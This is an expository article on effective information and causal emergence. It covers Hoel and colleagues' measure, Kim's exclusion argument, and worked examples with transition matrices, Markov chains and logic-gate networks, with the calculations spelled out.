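# Effective information and causal emergence: at which scale does an agent's causal power lie?

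## What does it mean to ask at which scale a system's causal power lies?

Effective information measures, in bits, how strongly a system's present state determines its next state. Causal emergence is the claim that this quantity can be higher for a coarse description of a system than for the most detailed one. Both ideas come from neuroscience and information theory, but they address an old philosophical question. If a system can be described in terms of its smallest parts or in terms of larger wholes, at which scale do the causes of its behaviour lie? Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed to settle this question by measurement.

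### One system under several descriptions

We usually describe the air in a room by its temperature, but in principle we could list the position and speed of every molecule. Both descriptions are of the same air at the same moment, and they differ only in how much detail they keep.

The *microscale* is the finest description under study, and a *microstate* is one state in that description. The microscale can be coarser than fundamental physics. For someone studying a network of neurons, it may be a list of which neurons are firing. A *macrostate* is a group of microstates treated as one state, and a *macroscale* is a description made of macrostates. *Coarse-graining* is the rule that sorts microstates into groups. For example, ten neurons that each either fire or stay silent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. If the rule is to count how many fire, there are eleven macrostates, from zero to ten,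 and the macrostate "six" covers 210 microstates. Philosophers call such a macrostate multiply realizable, because many different arrangements of the parts would each amount to it.

Most things people care about can be described at several scales. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, gives the example of a computer, which can be described as circuitry, as machine code, or as an operating system with its applications. A person can be described as atoms, as cells, or as somebody who makes decisions. A group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) might be described as a hundred separate programs that pass messages, or as one organisation with a job to do. Neuroscientists regularly have to choose a scale. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, asked whether models of the brain should represent single neurons,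 small columns of neurons or whole regions, and over milliseconds or seconds.

Different scales also give different answers to the question "what caused this?". Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* gives the example of a fatal drunk-driving accident. A doctor names a ruptured organ, a psychologist names impaired judgement, and a sociologist points to permissive attitudes towards alcohol. There are many other candidate scales, since even eight states can be sorted into groups in 4,140 ways. Most of these groupings are useless, just as grouping a computer's logic gates at random would not help anyone learn how it works.

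### Supervenience

Everyone in this debate can accept that the state of a room's molecules fixes its temperature. The usual word for this relation is *supervenience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. Two rooms whose molecules match exactly cannot differ in temperature, but two rooms at the same temperature will almost always differ in their molecules.

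It matters what a property supervenes on. The encyclopedia's example is a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because those supervene on the canvas. But it may sell for a different price at auction, because the price depends on who painted it, which no inspection of the molecules would reveal.

Hoel and his co-authors accept supervenience. In their models, once the microscale is fixed, every macroscale follows from it. But supervenience leaves open whether the macroscale reduces to the microscale. Everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether supervenience is enough depends on what one takes reduction to demand. Even if the molecules fix the temperature, it takes a further argument to show that only the molecules cause anything.

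### Prediction, observation and intervention

Suppose the thermostat reads 20°C and somebody asks what caused the reading. The exact state of every molecule would in principle be enough to predict it. Hoel argues that this microstate is still a poor answer because it was not necessary, since a vast number of other arrangements would have led to the same reading. The temperature was necessary, because a different temperature would have produced a different reading.

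A reductionist can reasonably reply that the temperature does well in this comparison because a thermostat is built to respond to temperature, and that the exact microstate was still sufficient for the reading. So the example does not show that macrostates are better causes in general. It does show that whether a cause is enough to produce its effect is a different question from whether the effect would have happened without it. People often confuse the two, and a measure of causal strength has to account for both.

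It also has to separate causes from correlations. Swimwear sales in June predict air-conditioner sales in July, but a ban on swimwear would not stop anybody from buying an air conditioner. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*x*) for an *intervention*, which sets a variable to the value *x* from outside, to distinguish it from observing that the variable has that value. Sometimes observation cannot settle what causes what. Consider an element with two states, 0 and 1, whose next state always copies its present one. If it is at 1 when somebody begins to watch, it will stay at 1, and the record will not show what follows a 0. An experimenter has to set it to 0 to find out that it then stays at 0, and that its next state therefore depends entirely on its present one.

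The results of such interventions go into a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of a light switch and a faulty bulb that is off 20% of the time when the switch is up.

| Intervention | Next: bulb on | Next: bulb off |
|---|---|---|
| do(switch up) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| do(switch down) | 0 | 1 |

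Each row adds up to 1. For a system that evolves on its own, the rows are the possible present states of the whole system and the columns are the same states one step later. The copying element has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A transition matrix gives the probability of each next state given the current one, but not how often each state occurs. Summarising the matrix in a single number therefore also requires an *intervention distribution*, the probability with which the experimenter makes each intervention. Hoel and his colleagues give every state the same probability, as in a randomised trial with groups of equal size. This is the *uniform* or *maximum-entropy* distribution, and a good part of the later dispute about causal emergence concerns whether this choice is justified.

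### Entropy and mutual information

The single number comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty of a variable is its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and it takes one yes-or-no question to find out how it landed. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right and there is less to find out. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

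*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts the light switch up for heads and down for tails, while a colleague in the next room sees only the bulb. The mutual information between the toss and the bulb is the number of bits the colleague learns about the toss by seeing the bulb.

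With a bulb that works, she learns everything. Light means heads and darkness means tails, so her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. With the faulty bulb there are two cases:

- The light is on. This happens 40% of the time (half of the tosses are heads, and the bulb lights in 80% of those). She knows that the toss was heads, and no uncertainty remains.
- The light is off. This happens 60% of the time. The toss was probably tails, but there is one chance in six that it was heads and the bulb failed. An uncertainty of 0.65 bits remains.

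On average she is left with 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so she has learned 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits. The drop from 1 bit to 0.61 bits measures how much the faulty bulb has weakened the causal relation between switch and light. Effective information is the same quantity, the mutual information between a present state that the experimenter sets at random, with each state equally likely, and the state that follows.

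### The exclusion argument

The reason anybody needs such a number is an argument that macroscales have no causes to offer. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, gave it its best-known form, and he aimed it at the view that the mind depends on the brain without being the same thing as the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as four principles, each of them plausible, which do not seem to be true together:

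- Some events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Neurons release transmitters, muscle fibres contract, and Jennie's arm moves.
- Mental causes are distinct from physical ones.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a case of genuine overdetermination, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house at the same moment.

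The exception for overdetermination does not apply to Jennie's wish for a peach, because the wish supervenes on the activity of her neurons, whereas the match and the lightning are independent of each other. So if that neural activity is sufficient to move her arm, the wish makes no further causal contribution.

The second principle does not depend on determinism. If physics is fundamentally random, we can restate it to say that earlier physical events fix the *probability* of each later one. That is close to saying that the microscale has a complete transition matrix.

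Kim's target was the mind, but his reasoning may apply more widely. If neurons exclude wishes as causes, then chemistry seems to exclude neurons, and microphysics to exclude chemistry. If physics has no lowest level, it seems that no level has causal power. Most ordinary explanations would then fail. In a post on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel imagines a parent who tells a child that the water is hot because "I turned the hot water faucet on". Every term in that explanation refers to something at a macroscale.

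Kim denied that the argument extends in this way. He pointed out that a 10 kg table makes a scale read 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal could do alone, so the whole has a causal power that no part has. His critics answered that the top and the pedestal can do it together. The parts and the table do not each add 10 kg to make the scale read 20 kg. This seems right, and it means that a whole has to compete with all of its parts and their arrangement, not with each part alone.

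Several solutions have been proposed, each with drawbacks. Kim rejected the third principle and held that the wish is identical to the neural event, so they are not competing causes. Others reject the fourth and hold that an effect can have two sufficient causes when one depends on the other, as when a boxer's fist and his knuckles both move the punching bag. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution has won wide acceptance.

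### The proposal to measure

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi came at the problem from a different side. People had long offered ant colonies, flocks, brains and societies as examples of emergence, but mostly on qualitative grounds, and it was unclear what would make one system truly emergent and another reducible to its parts. Hoel and colleagues held that the assumption that only the microscale does causal work can be put to the test, provided that one has a proper measure of causation. They adopted effective information, which Tononi had already used in work with Olaf Sporns ten years earlier. The procedure runs as follows:

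1. Set the system to each of its microstates with equal probability and record the transition matrix.
2. Choose a coarse-graining. Set the system to each *macrostate* with equal probability, averaging over the microstates inside it, and record the smaller transition matrix that results.
3. Calculate effective information for both matrices.
4. Repeat for every other permitted coarse-graining and see where the maximum falls.

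A system shows causal emergence if its effective information is highest at a macroscale, and causal reduction if it is highest at the microscale. Which one occurs depends on how the system works. Hoel and colleagues found causal emergence in some small simulated systems. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) call Hoel and colleagues' theory the first quantitative theory of emergence based on Markov dynamics (step-by-step change in which the next state depends only on the present one) and on measuring causality through intervention.

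It is less clear how such a result affects the exclusion argument. Hoel has written that the theory "flipped the exclusion argument on its head", since the macroscale turned out to have more causal power and the microscale was now in danger of exclusion. But a high score for the macroscale does not contradict any of the four principles, because the microscale still fixes everything that happens. The theory changes the meaning of "causal power" from being a sufficient cause to having a strong and specific relation to the effect. Someone who sides with Kim could accept every number in the 2013 paper and reply that the exclusion argument was never about strength in this sense. The proposal therefore depends on whether effective information is a good measure of causal power, and on whether using equal probabilities at each scale makes the comparison fair.

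Hoel later applied the idea to agents, by which he means beings with intentions and goal-directed behaviour. In 2017 he told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real", and that "my atoms made me do it" might be provably false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute hardly anything in Hoel's essay on agents, because reductionists also move to higher levels of description when they want useful predictions and causal stories. Hoel makes the stronger claim that the higher-level causes exist, and are not just a convenient way of talking.

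## How is effective information calculated?

### From the parts of a network to whole systems

Effective information began as a measure of how strongly one part of a network can influence another. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) traces it to two papers on consciousness, *Information measures for conscious experience* (Tononi, 2001) and *Measuring information integration* (Tononi and Sporns, 2003).

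Tononi and Sporns wanted to measure how well a network such as the brain integrates information. They took a group of elements, cut it into two parts, A and B, and asked what A could do to B. To find out, they fed random noise into A's outgoing connections and measured how varied B's responses were. Tononi's later paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, writes this as

EI(A→B) = MI(A at maximum entropy; B)

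where MI stands for mutual information, and "at maximum entropy" means that every combination of A's outputs is equally likely. Because the noise comes from outside, B has no influence on A, so whatever information the two share must come from A's effect on B. The noise also covers everything that A could do, including things that A would rarely do if left alone.

Tononi and Sporns then looked for the cut across which the two parts could exchange the least effective information. They called this minimum Φ and took it as the group's capacity to integrate information. If a group consists of two halves that don't affect each other, the effective information across the cut between them is zero, and so is Φ.

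*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* then applied effective information to a whole system in one particular state. In an example it gives, two pairs of elements have no connection with each other. Together they generate 4 bits of effective information, but each pair generates 2 bits by itself, so the total gives no reason to regard the four elements as one entity. The same is true of the version that Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used in 2013, because the scores of unconnected systems add up.

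In the 2013 version, A is the whole system now and B is the same system one step later. Hoel describes the result as the effectiveness of the system "onto itself". Several other researchers had arrived at similar measures under other names, including "information flow" and "causal specificity". *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), the published version of Hoel's paper, keeps the name "effective information" because that name came first and the 2013 work on causal emergence had used it.

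### The procedure

For a system with n possible states, the calculation has four steps:

1. Set the system to each of its n states with probability 1/n, and record the transition matrix.
2. Average the rows. The result is the *effect distribution*, which gives the probability of each next state for somebody who does not know which intervention the experimenter made.
3. Measure how far each row differs from the effect distribution. This is the *effect information* of that state, or how much difference it makes to put the system in that state and not in one picked at random.
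4. Average these differences over the n states.

The third step uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and outcomes with P(x) = 0 add nothing. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as P puts more of its probability on outcomes that Q makes unlikely. The whole calculation is then

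EI = (1/n) Σ D(row ‖ effect distribution)

The faulty light bulb from the previous section has the rows (0.8, 0.2) for "up" and (0, 1) for "down", which average to 0.4 on and 0.6 off. The divergence from this average is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.6) = 0.48 bits for the "up" row and log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits for the "down" row. Putting the switch down makes the bigger difference because the bulb is then certain to be off. The effective information is the average of the two divergences, 0.61 bits.

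This is the same 0.61 bits that the colleague in the next room learned about the coin toss by looking at the bulb. The agreement is no accident. The usual formula for mutual information is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ (p(y|x) / p(y))

where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x. If X is the intervention and every p(x) equals 1/n, then p(y|x) is an entry in the transition matrix, p(y) is an entry in the effect distribution, and the formula becomes the one above. The colleague reasoned from the effect back to its cause, and the four steps go from cause to effect. Mutual information is the same in both directions.

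The calculation assumes that a system's next state depends only on its present one. Hoel and colleagues built a system that violates this assumption, with elements that respond to bursts of two spikes and therefore need two time steps to respond. Its effective information was 0.16 bits over one step and 1.38 bits over two, so the experimenter has to choose a time step long enough for the mechanism to operate.

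### Three chains with four states

Hoel illustrates the measure with three Markov chains, each with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each cell in the table lists the probabilities that the next state will be each of these, in that order.

| Set the system to | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
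| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 11 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Effect distribution | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Chain 1 follows a fixed cycle from 00 to 10 to 11 to 01 and back to 00. Each row has a single 1 where the effect distribution has 1/4, so each divergence is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. EI is therefore 2 bits, the maximum for four states. Anyone who knows the chain's present state can work out its entire future and past.

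In chain 2, the first two states lead to 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability, and the last two always lead to 11. For each of the first two rows, the divergence is 3 × 1/3 × log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/6) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For each of the last two, it is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), which is also 1 bit. So EI is 1 bit. The next state reveals only whether the experimenter set the system to one of the first two states or one of the last two.

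In chain 3, every row is identical to the effect distribution, so the state the experimenter chooses doesn't affect the probabilities of the next state. Every ratio inside the logarithm is 1, every logarithm is zero, and EI is 0 bits.

These scores do not depend on how active the system is. If each of the four states always led to itself, the matrix would again have a single 1 in each row and column, and the system would score 2 bits, as the cycle does. EI measures how well the present state determines the next one, and in a system that never changes, the present state does so perfectly.

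### Determinism and degeneracy

A system can lose effective information in two ways. Its states can lead to unpredictable results, or different states can lead to the same result. A little algebra separates the two. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and eⱼ for the probability of state j in the effect distribution. Then

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ (pᵢⱼ / eⱼ)

The ratio stays the same if we multiply the top and the bottom by n, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Since eⱼ is the average of the pᵢⱼ over all the rows, this gives

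EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ (n pᵢⱼ) − Σⱼ eⱼ log₂ (n eⱼ)

The first term is the average divergence of the rows from the uniform distribution, and the second is the divergence of the effect distribution from the uniform distribution. Neither can be larger than log₂ n, so dividing by log₂ n turns them into numbers between 0 and 1:

- determinism = (1/n) Σ D(row ‖ uniform) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = D(effect distribution ‖ uniform) / log₂ n
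- effectiveness = determinism − degeneracy

It follows that

EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has one certain successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 0 if the effects, taken over all interventions, spread evenly over the states, and 1 if they all land on the same state. In chain 2, the first two rows diverge from the uniform distribution by log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits and the last two by 2 bits. The average is 1.21 bits, and dividing by 2 gives a determinism of 0.60. The effect distribution is weighted towards 11 and diverges from the uniform distribution by 0.21 bits, which gives a degeneracy of 0.10.

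The next table adds two deterministic chains in which different states share a successor. The published version of Hoel's paper uses the first.

| Chain | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 (cycle) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chain 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Chain 3 (pure noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00, 01 and 10 lead to 00; 11 stays at 11 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
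| All four states lead to 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row also shows that EI can be an average of very unequal contributions. Setting the system to 11 contributes 2 bits, because no other state leads to 11. Setting it to any of the other three states contributes only 0.42 bits, because the system would probably have gone to 00 anyway.

Hoel identifies determinism with sufficiency (the cause is enough to produce the effect) and degeneracy with a lack of necessity (the effect could have come about without that cause). Determinism matches sufficiency well, but degeneracy matches a lack of necessity only loosely. In chain 3, no state is necessary for any effect, since any state can follow any other, yet the degeneracy is zero. Hoel and colleagues explain that degeneracy counts only convergence that noise does not produce, so the noise in chain 3 lowers only its determinism. Effectiveness,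 the difference between the two numbers, is easier to interpret than degeneracy alone. It is 1 only if each state leads to one successor that it shares with no other state, which makes each cause both sufficient and necessary for its effect.

*Emergence as the conversion of information* leaves determinism and degeneracy in bits instead of dividing them by log₂ n, so EI is determinism minus degeneracy. By that convention, chain 1 has a determinism of 2 bits, and the cycle and the frozen system still have equal values.

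### Why the number of states counts

Effectiveness by itself ignores how many alternatives there are. Hoel compares a light switch, which turns a bulb on or off, with a dial that has 256 positions and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. If both work perfectly, each position is sufficient and necessary for its effect, and both devices have an effectiveness of 1. But the switch has an EI of log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the dial has log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The dial's higher EI reflects the far greater control it gives a person over the light.

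However, the extra positions raise EI only if they have different effects. Suppose a fault leaves the bulb at full brightness when the dial is in the upper half of its range and dark when it is in the lower half. Each position still determines the brightness with certainty, so determinism is 1. But the effects fall on only two of the 256 levels, so degeneracy is 7/8, effectiveness is 1/8, and EI is 1 bit, the same as for a two-position switch.

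A small system can therefore have more effective information than a large one, if the ratio of its effectiveness to the large system's is greater than the ratio of the large system's log₂ n to its own. The dial has eight times the switch's log₂ n, so a dial with an effectiveness of 0.1 has 0.8 bits of effective information, less than the 1 bit of a switch that works. For the same reason, a coarse description of a system can have more effective information than a detailed one, even though grouping states always reduces their number.

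It is less obvious that a measure of causal strength should depend on size. A perfect dial with 512 levels has 9 bits of effective information, one more than a perfect dial with 256, although the two are equally reliable. In these papers, Hoel holds that a causal model with more states should contain more information, and that the dial has correspondingly more influence than the switch. He has since changed his approach, and Causal Emergence 2.0 drops the size term.

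### Why the interventions are equally likely

The formula gives every state a weight of 1/n, however often the system visits it, even if it never does. Hoel's first defence of this is that the calculation should work like a randomised trial. In a trial that compares two treatments, researchers assign patients at random so that the patients' histories cannot distort the comparison. An experimenter can likewise toss a coin to decide whether to put the switch up or down. She doesn't need to know beforehand what the switch does, and she tries both positions.

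The second part of the defence is that how often a cause occurs has nothing to do with how it works. If a household leaves a light on 90% of the time, the observed mutual information between switch and bulb is only 0.47 bits, even though the bulb works perfectly, because the switch's position varies so little. If the household never turns the light off, the figure falls to zero, although the wiring is the same. Intervening to set the switch on and off equally often gives 1 bit in every household, because the result then depends only on the transition matrix and not on the household's habits.

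This also means that EI takes account of states the system may never have been in. Hoel regards that as an advantage and connects EI with what Judea Pearl calls deep understanding, which includes knowing "how things will behave under new hypothetical circumstances". For a light switch this is clearly right, since an electrician wants to know what both positions do, even if the family never uses one of them.

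The argument is a strong reason not to use observed frequencies, but a weaker reason to use equal probabilities in particular. A trial that randomly assigns 70% of its patients to one treatment can also recover the whole transition matrix, and Scott Aaronson has objected that the choice of equal probabilities is arbitrary.

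## How can a coarser description have more effective information than a finer one?

Effective information (EI) is effectiveness multiplied by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. A coarser description has fewer states, so its EI can be higher only if its effectiveness rises enough to make up for the smaller log₂ n. Whether it does depends on the transition matrix and on how the states are grouped.

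### Setting a system to a macrostate

An experimenter can easily set a light switch to "up". It is less clear what it would mean to set ten neurons to "six are firing", since 210 microstates fit that description. Hoel and colleagues propose that she should try all of them equally often and average the results:

do(macrostate) = (1/k) Σ do(microstate i)

where the sum runs over the k microstates in the group. This treats the microstates in a group as equally likely, an assumption that critics of the theory dispute. The macroscale transition matrix then follows from the microscale one in two steps:

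1. Average the rows of the microstates in each group. This gives the effects of setting the system to that macrostate.
2. Within each averaged row, add up the entries for the microstates in each group, because a move to any of them is a move to the same macrostate.

In chain 2 from the previous section, 00 and 01 each lead to 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability, while 10 and 11 always lead to 11. We can group 00 and 01 into a macrostate A, and 10 and 11 into a macrostate B. The rows for 00 and 01 are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), so their average is the same. Adding the entries within each group shows that A leads to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. B always leads to B. The macroscale matrix therefore has the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1).

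If the experimenter sets each macrostate half of the time, the effect distribution is (1/3, 2/3), the two divergences are 0.33 and 0.58 bits, and EI is 0.46 bits. This is less than the microscale's 1 bit because the grouping merges states 10 and 11. State 10 can follow 00 or 01 but never 10 or 11, so at the microscale its appearance shows that the system started in A. State 11 follows only 10 or 11, so merging the two loses that information.

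One grouping with low EI doesn't rule out a better one, so we try every grouping and keep the one with the highest EI. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, counting the microscale itself. For chain 2, none of the other fourteen reaches 1 bit, so the chain is a case of causal reduction.

When the states are made up of elements, such as neurons or logic gates, Hoel and colleagues allow only groupings that do not keep track of which element is in which state. For two elements that are each 0 or 1, a grouping may count 11 as "on" and 00, 01 and 10 as "off". It may not put 00 and 01 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other, because that tracks the first element and ignores the second. Without this rule, they argue, the macroscale would contain microscale information that could offset its smaller number of states.

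The search quickly becomes impractical. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a researcher must either choose a coarse-graining beforehand or find one by maximising EI, which is hard for large systems. Some groupings can be ruled out, because a grouping cannot have more EI than the microscale if its effectiveness is no higher than the microscale's, or if the microscale's EI is above log₂ of the number of macrostates.

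### One stable state and seven noisy ones

Hoel illustrates causal emergence with a chain of eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, with a probability of 1/7 each, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effect distribution is uniform, with 1/8 for every state. Setting the system to one of the first seven states therefore makes a difference of only log₂(1/7 ÷ 1/8) = 0.19 bits, while setting it to the eighth makes a difference of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is

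EI = (7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8 = 0.54 bits

(Hoel prints 0.55). The maximum for eight states is 3 bits, so the effectiveness is only 0.18.

The figure of 0.54 bits is also the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in eight. The next state shows only whether the experimenter chose the eighth state. At the microscale she chooses it one time in eight, so the answer is usually no, as anyone would expect.

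Now group the first seven states into one macrostate and leave the eighth by itself. Each macrostate always leads to itself, so the macroscale matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and EI is 1 bit. This is the best of all the possible groupings. Hoel and colleagues split the change in EI into two parts, which add up to the total:

- gain in effectiveness = (macro effectiveness − micro effectiveness) × log₂(number of macrostates)
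- loss of size = micro effectiveness × (log₂(number of macrostates) − log₂(number of microstates))

Here the first part is (1 − 0.18) × 1 = +0.82 bits and the second is 0.18 × (1 − 3) = −0.36 bits, so the macroscale has 0.46 bits more effective information than the microscale. The loss from having fewer states is small because the microscale, with its eight states, has an effectiveness of only 0.18.

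The gap widens as the noisy group grows. With 1,023 states that move at random among themselves and one that stays put, EI at the microscale is about 0.01 bits, while the two-state grouping still has 1 bit. Hoel notes that the gap can approach but cannot exceed log₂ m, where m is the number of macrostates.

Grouping the seven states can increase effective information even when they are not identical. In a second version of the chain, Hoel gives each of them a different row of transition probabilities, although all seven still lead only to one another. The microscale then has 0.81 bits, of which 0.26 come from the differences among the seven states. The grouping discards those differences but still has more effective information, at 1 bit. It would have less if it discarded too much. If the seven states followed one another in a fixed cycle, the microscale would have 3 bits and the same grouping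 would still have only 1.

### Networks with and without noise

The 2013 paper used networks of simple elements instead of bare chains of states. One network has four AND gates, A, B, C and D. Each gate should switch on only when both of its inputs are on, but intrinsic noise makes it unreliable. The network has sixteen microstates and an EI of 1.15 bits. The best grouping treats A and B as one element and C and D as another, and counts each pair as "on" only if both of its gates are on. This leaves four macrostates with an EI of 1.55 bits. About nine-tenths of the gain in effectiveness comes from reduced noise.

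The choice of pairs alone does not guarantee a gain in EI. When *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* sorts the states of the same two pairs into "on" and "off" differently, EI falls to 0.18 bits, well below the microscale value.

Another network, loosely modelled on the brain, has nine neuron-like elements in three groups of three. The elements fire spontaneously, at slightly different rates, and respond to bursts of activity from the other groups. Hoel and colleagues merged each group into a single unit, and also merged pairs of time steps, so that each unit is inhibited, receptive or bursting. EI rose from 0.59 to 3.51 bits. Because they built the network to have such groups, the result is evidence that the effect can occur in a system with a few neuron-like features, but little evidence about whether it occurs in real neurons.

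A coarser description can have more effective information even when the network has no noise. The third network has six AND gates that work perfectly, arranged in a ring of three pairs. Both gates in a pair take their inputs from the two gates of the previous pair. The pair's next state is 11 if the previous pair is at 11, and 00 if the previous pair is at 00, 01 or 10. The network's present state fully determines its next state, so determinism is 1.

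If a pair is at 00, the pair before it could have been in any of three states, so the earlier state can't always be inferred from the later one. Each pair therefore contributes only 0.81 bits, the entropy of an event with a probability of one quarter, and EI is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. Degeneracy is 0.59. At the coarser scale, a pair counts as "on" if it is at 11 and "off" otherwise. Each pair then copies the state of the pair before it, so each of the eight macrostates has its own successor and EI is 3 bits. Compared with the finer description, higher effectiveness adds about 1.8 bits and the smaller state space removes about 1.2.

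The grouping works because the gates give the same output for 00, 01 and 10. The previous section's chain, in which 00, 01 and 10 all lead to 00 and 11 stays at 11, is a smaller example. Grouping its first three states into one raises its EI from 0.81 to 1 bit.

| System | log₂ n, micro → macro | Effectiveness, micro → macro | EI in bits, micro → macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chain | 3 → 1 | 0.18 → 1 | 0.54 → 1 |
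| Four noisy AND gates | 4 → 2 | 0.29 → 0.78 | 1.15 → 1.55 |
| Nine neuron-like elements | 18 → 4.75 | 0.03 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 3.51 |
| Six perfect AND gates | 6 → 3 | 0.41 → 1 | 2.43 → 3 |

In every row, the microscale is noisy, degenerate or both, so its effective information is below the maximum its number of states allows. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) tested several other measures of causal strength on a simple model and found the same pattern, with larger gains from coarse-graining when the microscale had low determinism and high degeneracy.

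### Macroscales as codes

It may still seem odd that a summary can contain more information than the thing it summarises. Hoel explains this through a result that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. Shannon studied noisy channels, such as a telephone line with interference. A channel has a fixed table of probabilities, p(y|x), for each output y given each input x, but the sender can choose how often to use each input. The *channel capacity* is the most mutual information that any choice can achieve:

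C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

Shannon proved that a suitable code lets a sender transmit over a noisy channel at any rate below its capacity, with errors as rare as she likes.

A transition matrix has the same form as a channel's table, with interventions as the inputs and next states as the outputs. Hoel defines a system's *causal capacity* as the highest EI it can reach as the intervention distribution varies. In his theory, the distribution varies only through the choice of description, so causal capacity can equal the channel capacity but not exceed it.

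His example is a channel with four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth leads only to itself. Suppose someone wants to send the twelve binary digits 001011010011 through this channel.

- With a microscale code, each state stands for two digits, so the message takes six uses of the channel. But the receiver can't tell the first three states apart. Each use carries 2 bits, of which 1.19 are lost, and 0.81 get through. The message will almost certainly arrive with errors.
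- With a macroscale code, any of the first three states stands for 0 and the fourth stands for 1. The message takes twelve uses, twice as many, but it arrives without any errors. Each use delivers 1 bit, which is the capacity of the channel.

Hoel concludes that a macroscale is a kind of error-correcting code that drops distinctions the system can't transmit reliably. He adds that people once thought Shannon's theorem, too, offered something for nothing.

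EI can rise at a macroscale because merging states changes the probabilities of the microstates. If those probabilities stay the same, merging states can never increase mutual information. *Emergence as the conversion of information*, which weights the states by how often the system visits them, states that total mutual information can only fall or stay the same at a macroscale. When the two macrostates of the four-state channel are equally likely, the fourth microstate receives half of the interventions instead of a quarter, and each of the others receives a sixth. Hoel writes that the macroscale "warps" the intervention distribution. The main dispute about the theory is whether the gain amounts to anything more than this.

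One weakness of the analogy is that a sender uses a code to get her message through, and it is not obvious that a system without a sender has any use for one. A related complaint is that the experimenter imposes the macroscale by the way she intervenes. Hoel answers that her interventions reveal a causal structure that is already there. He also suggests that a system's natural inputs may have regular frequencies, some of which may match a macroscale. That seems plausible for a sense organ or a circuit with a steady source of input. But the right scale would then depend on the system's surroundings as well as its transition matrix, whereas the original case for EI was that it depends on the matrix alone.

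### Why symmetric systems cannot show the effect

The link with channel capacity also shows that a system can't have causal emergence if its transition matrix is *weakly symmetric*, meaning that every row contains the same numbers, possibly in a different order, and every column has the same total. For such a matrix, the uniform input distribution achieves the channel capacity. The microscale's EI is calculated with that distribution, so it equals the capacity, which no grouping can exceed.

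Noise alone is not enough for causal emergence. Some states must also be more reliable or more distinctive causes than others, so that using them more often can increase effective information. For example, suppose a system has eight states in a ring and moves one place left or right with equal probability at each step. Every row of its transition matrix has two entries of 1/2 and six zeros, and every column adds up to 1. Noise reduces its effective information from a possible 3 bits to 2, but no other description of the system can have more than 2 bits. In Hoel's eight-state chain the columns also add up to 1, but the last row has a single 1 where the others have seven entries of 1/7, so the last state is a more reliable cause than the others.

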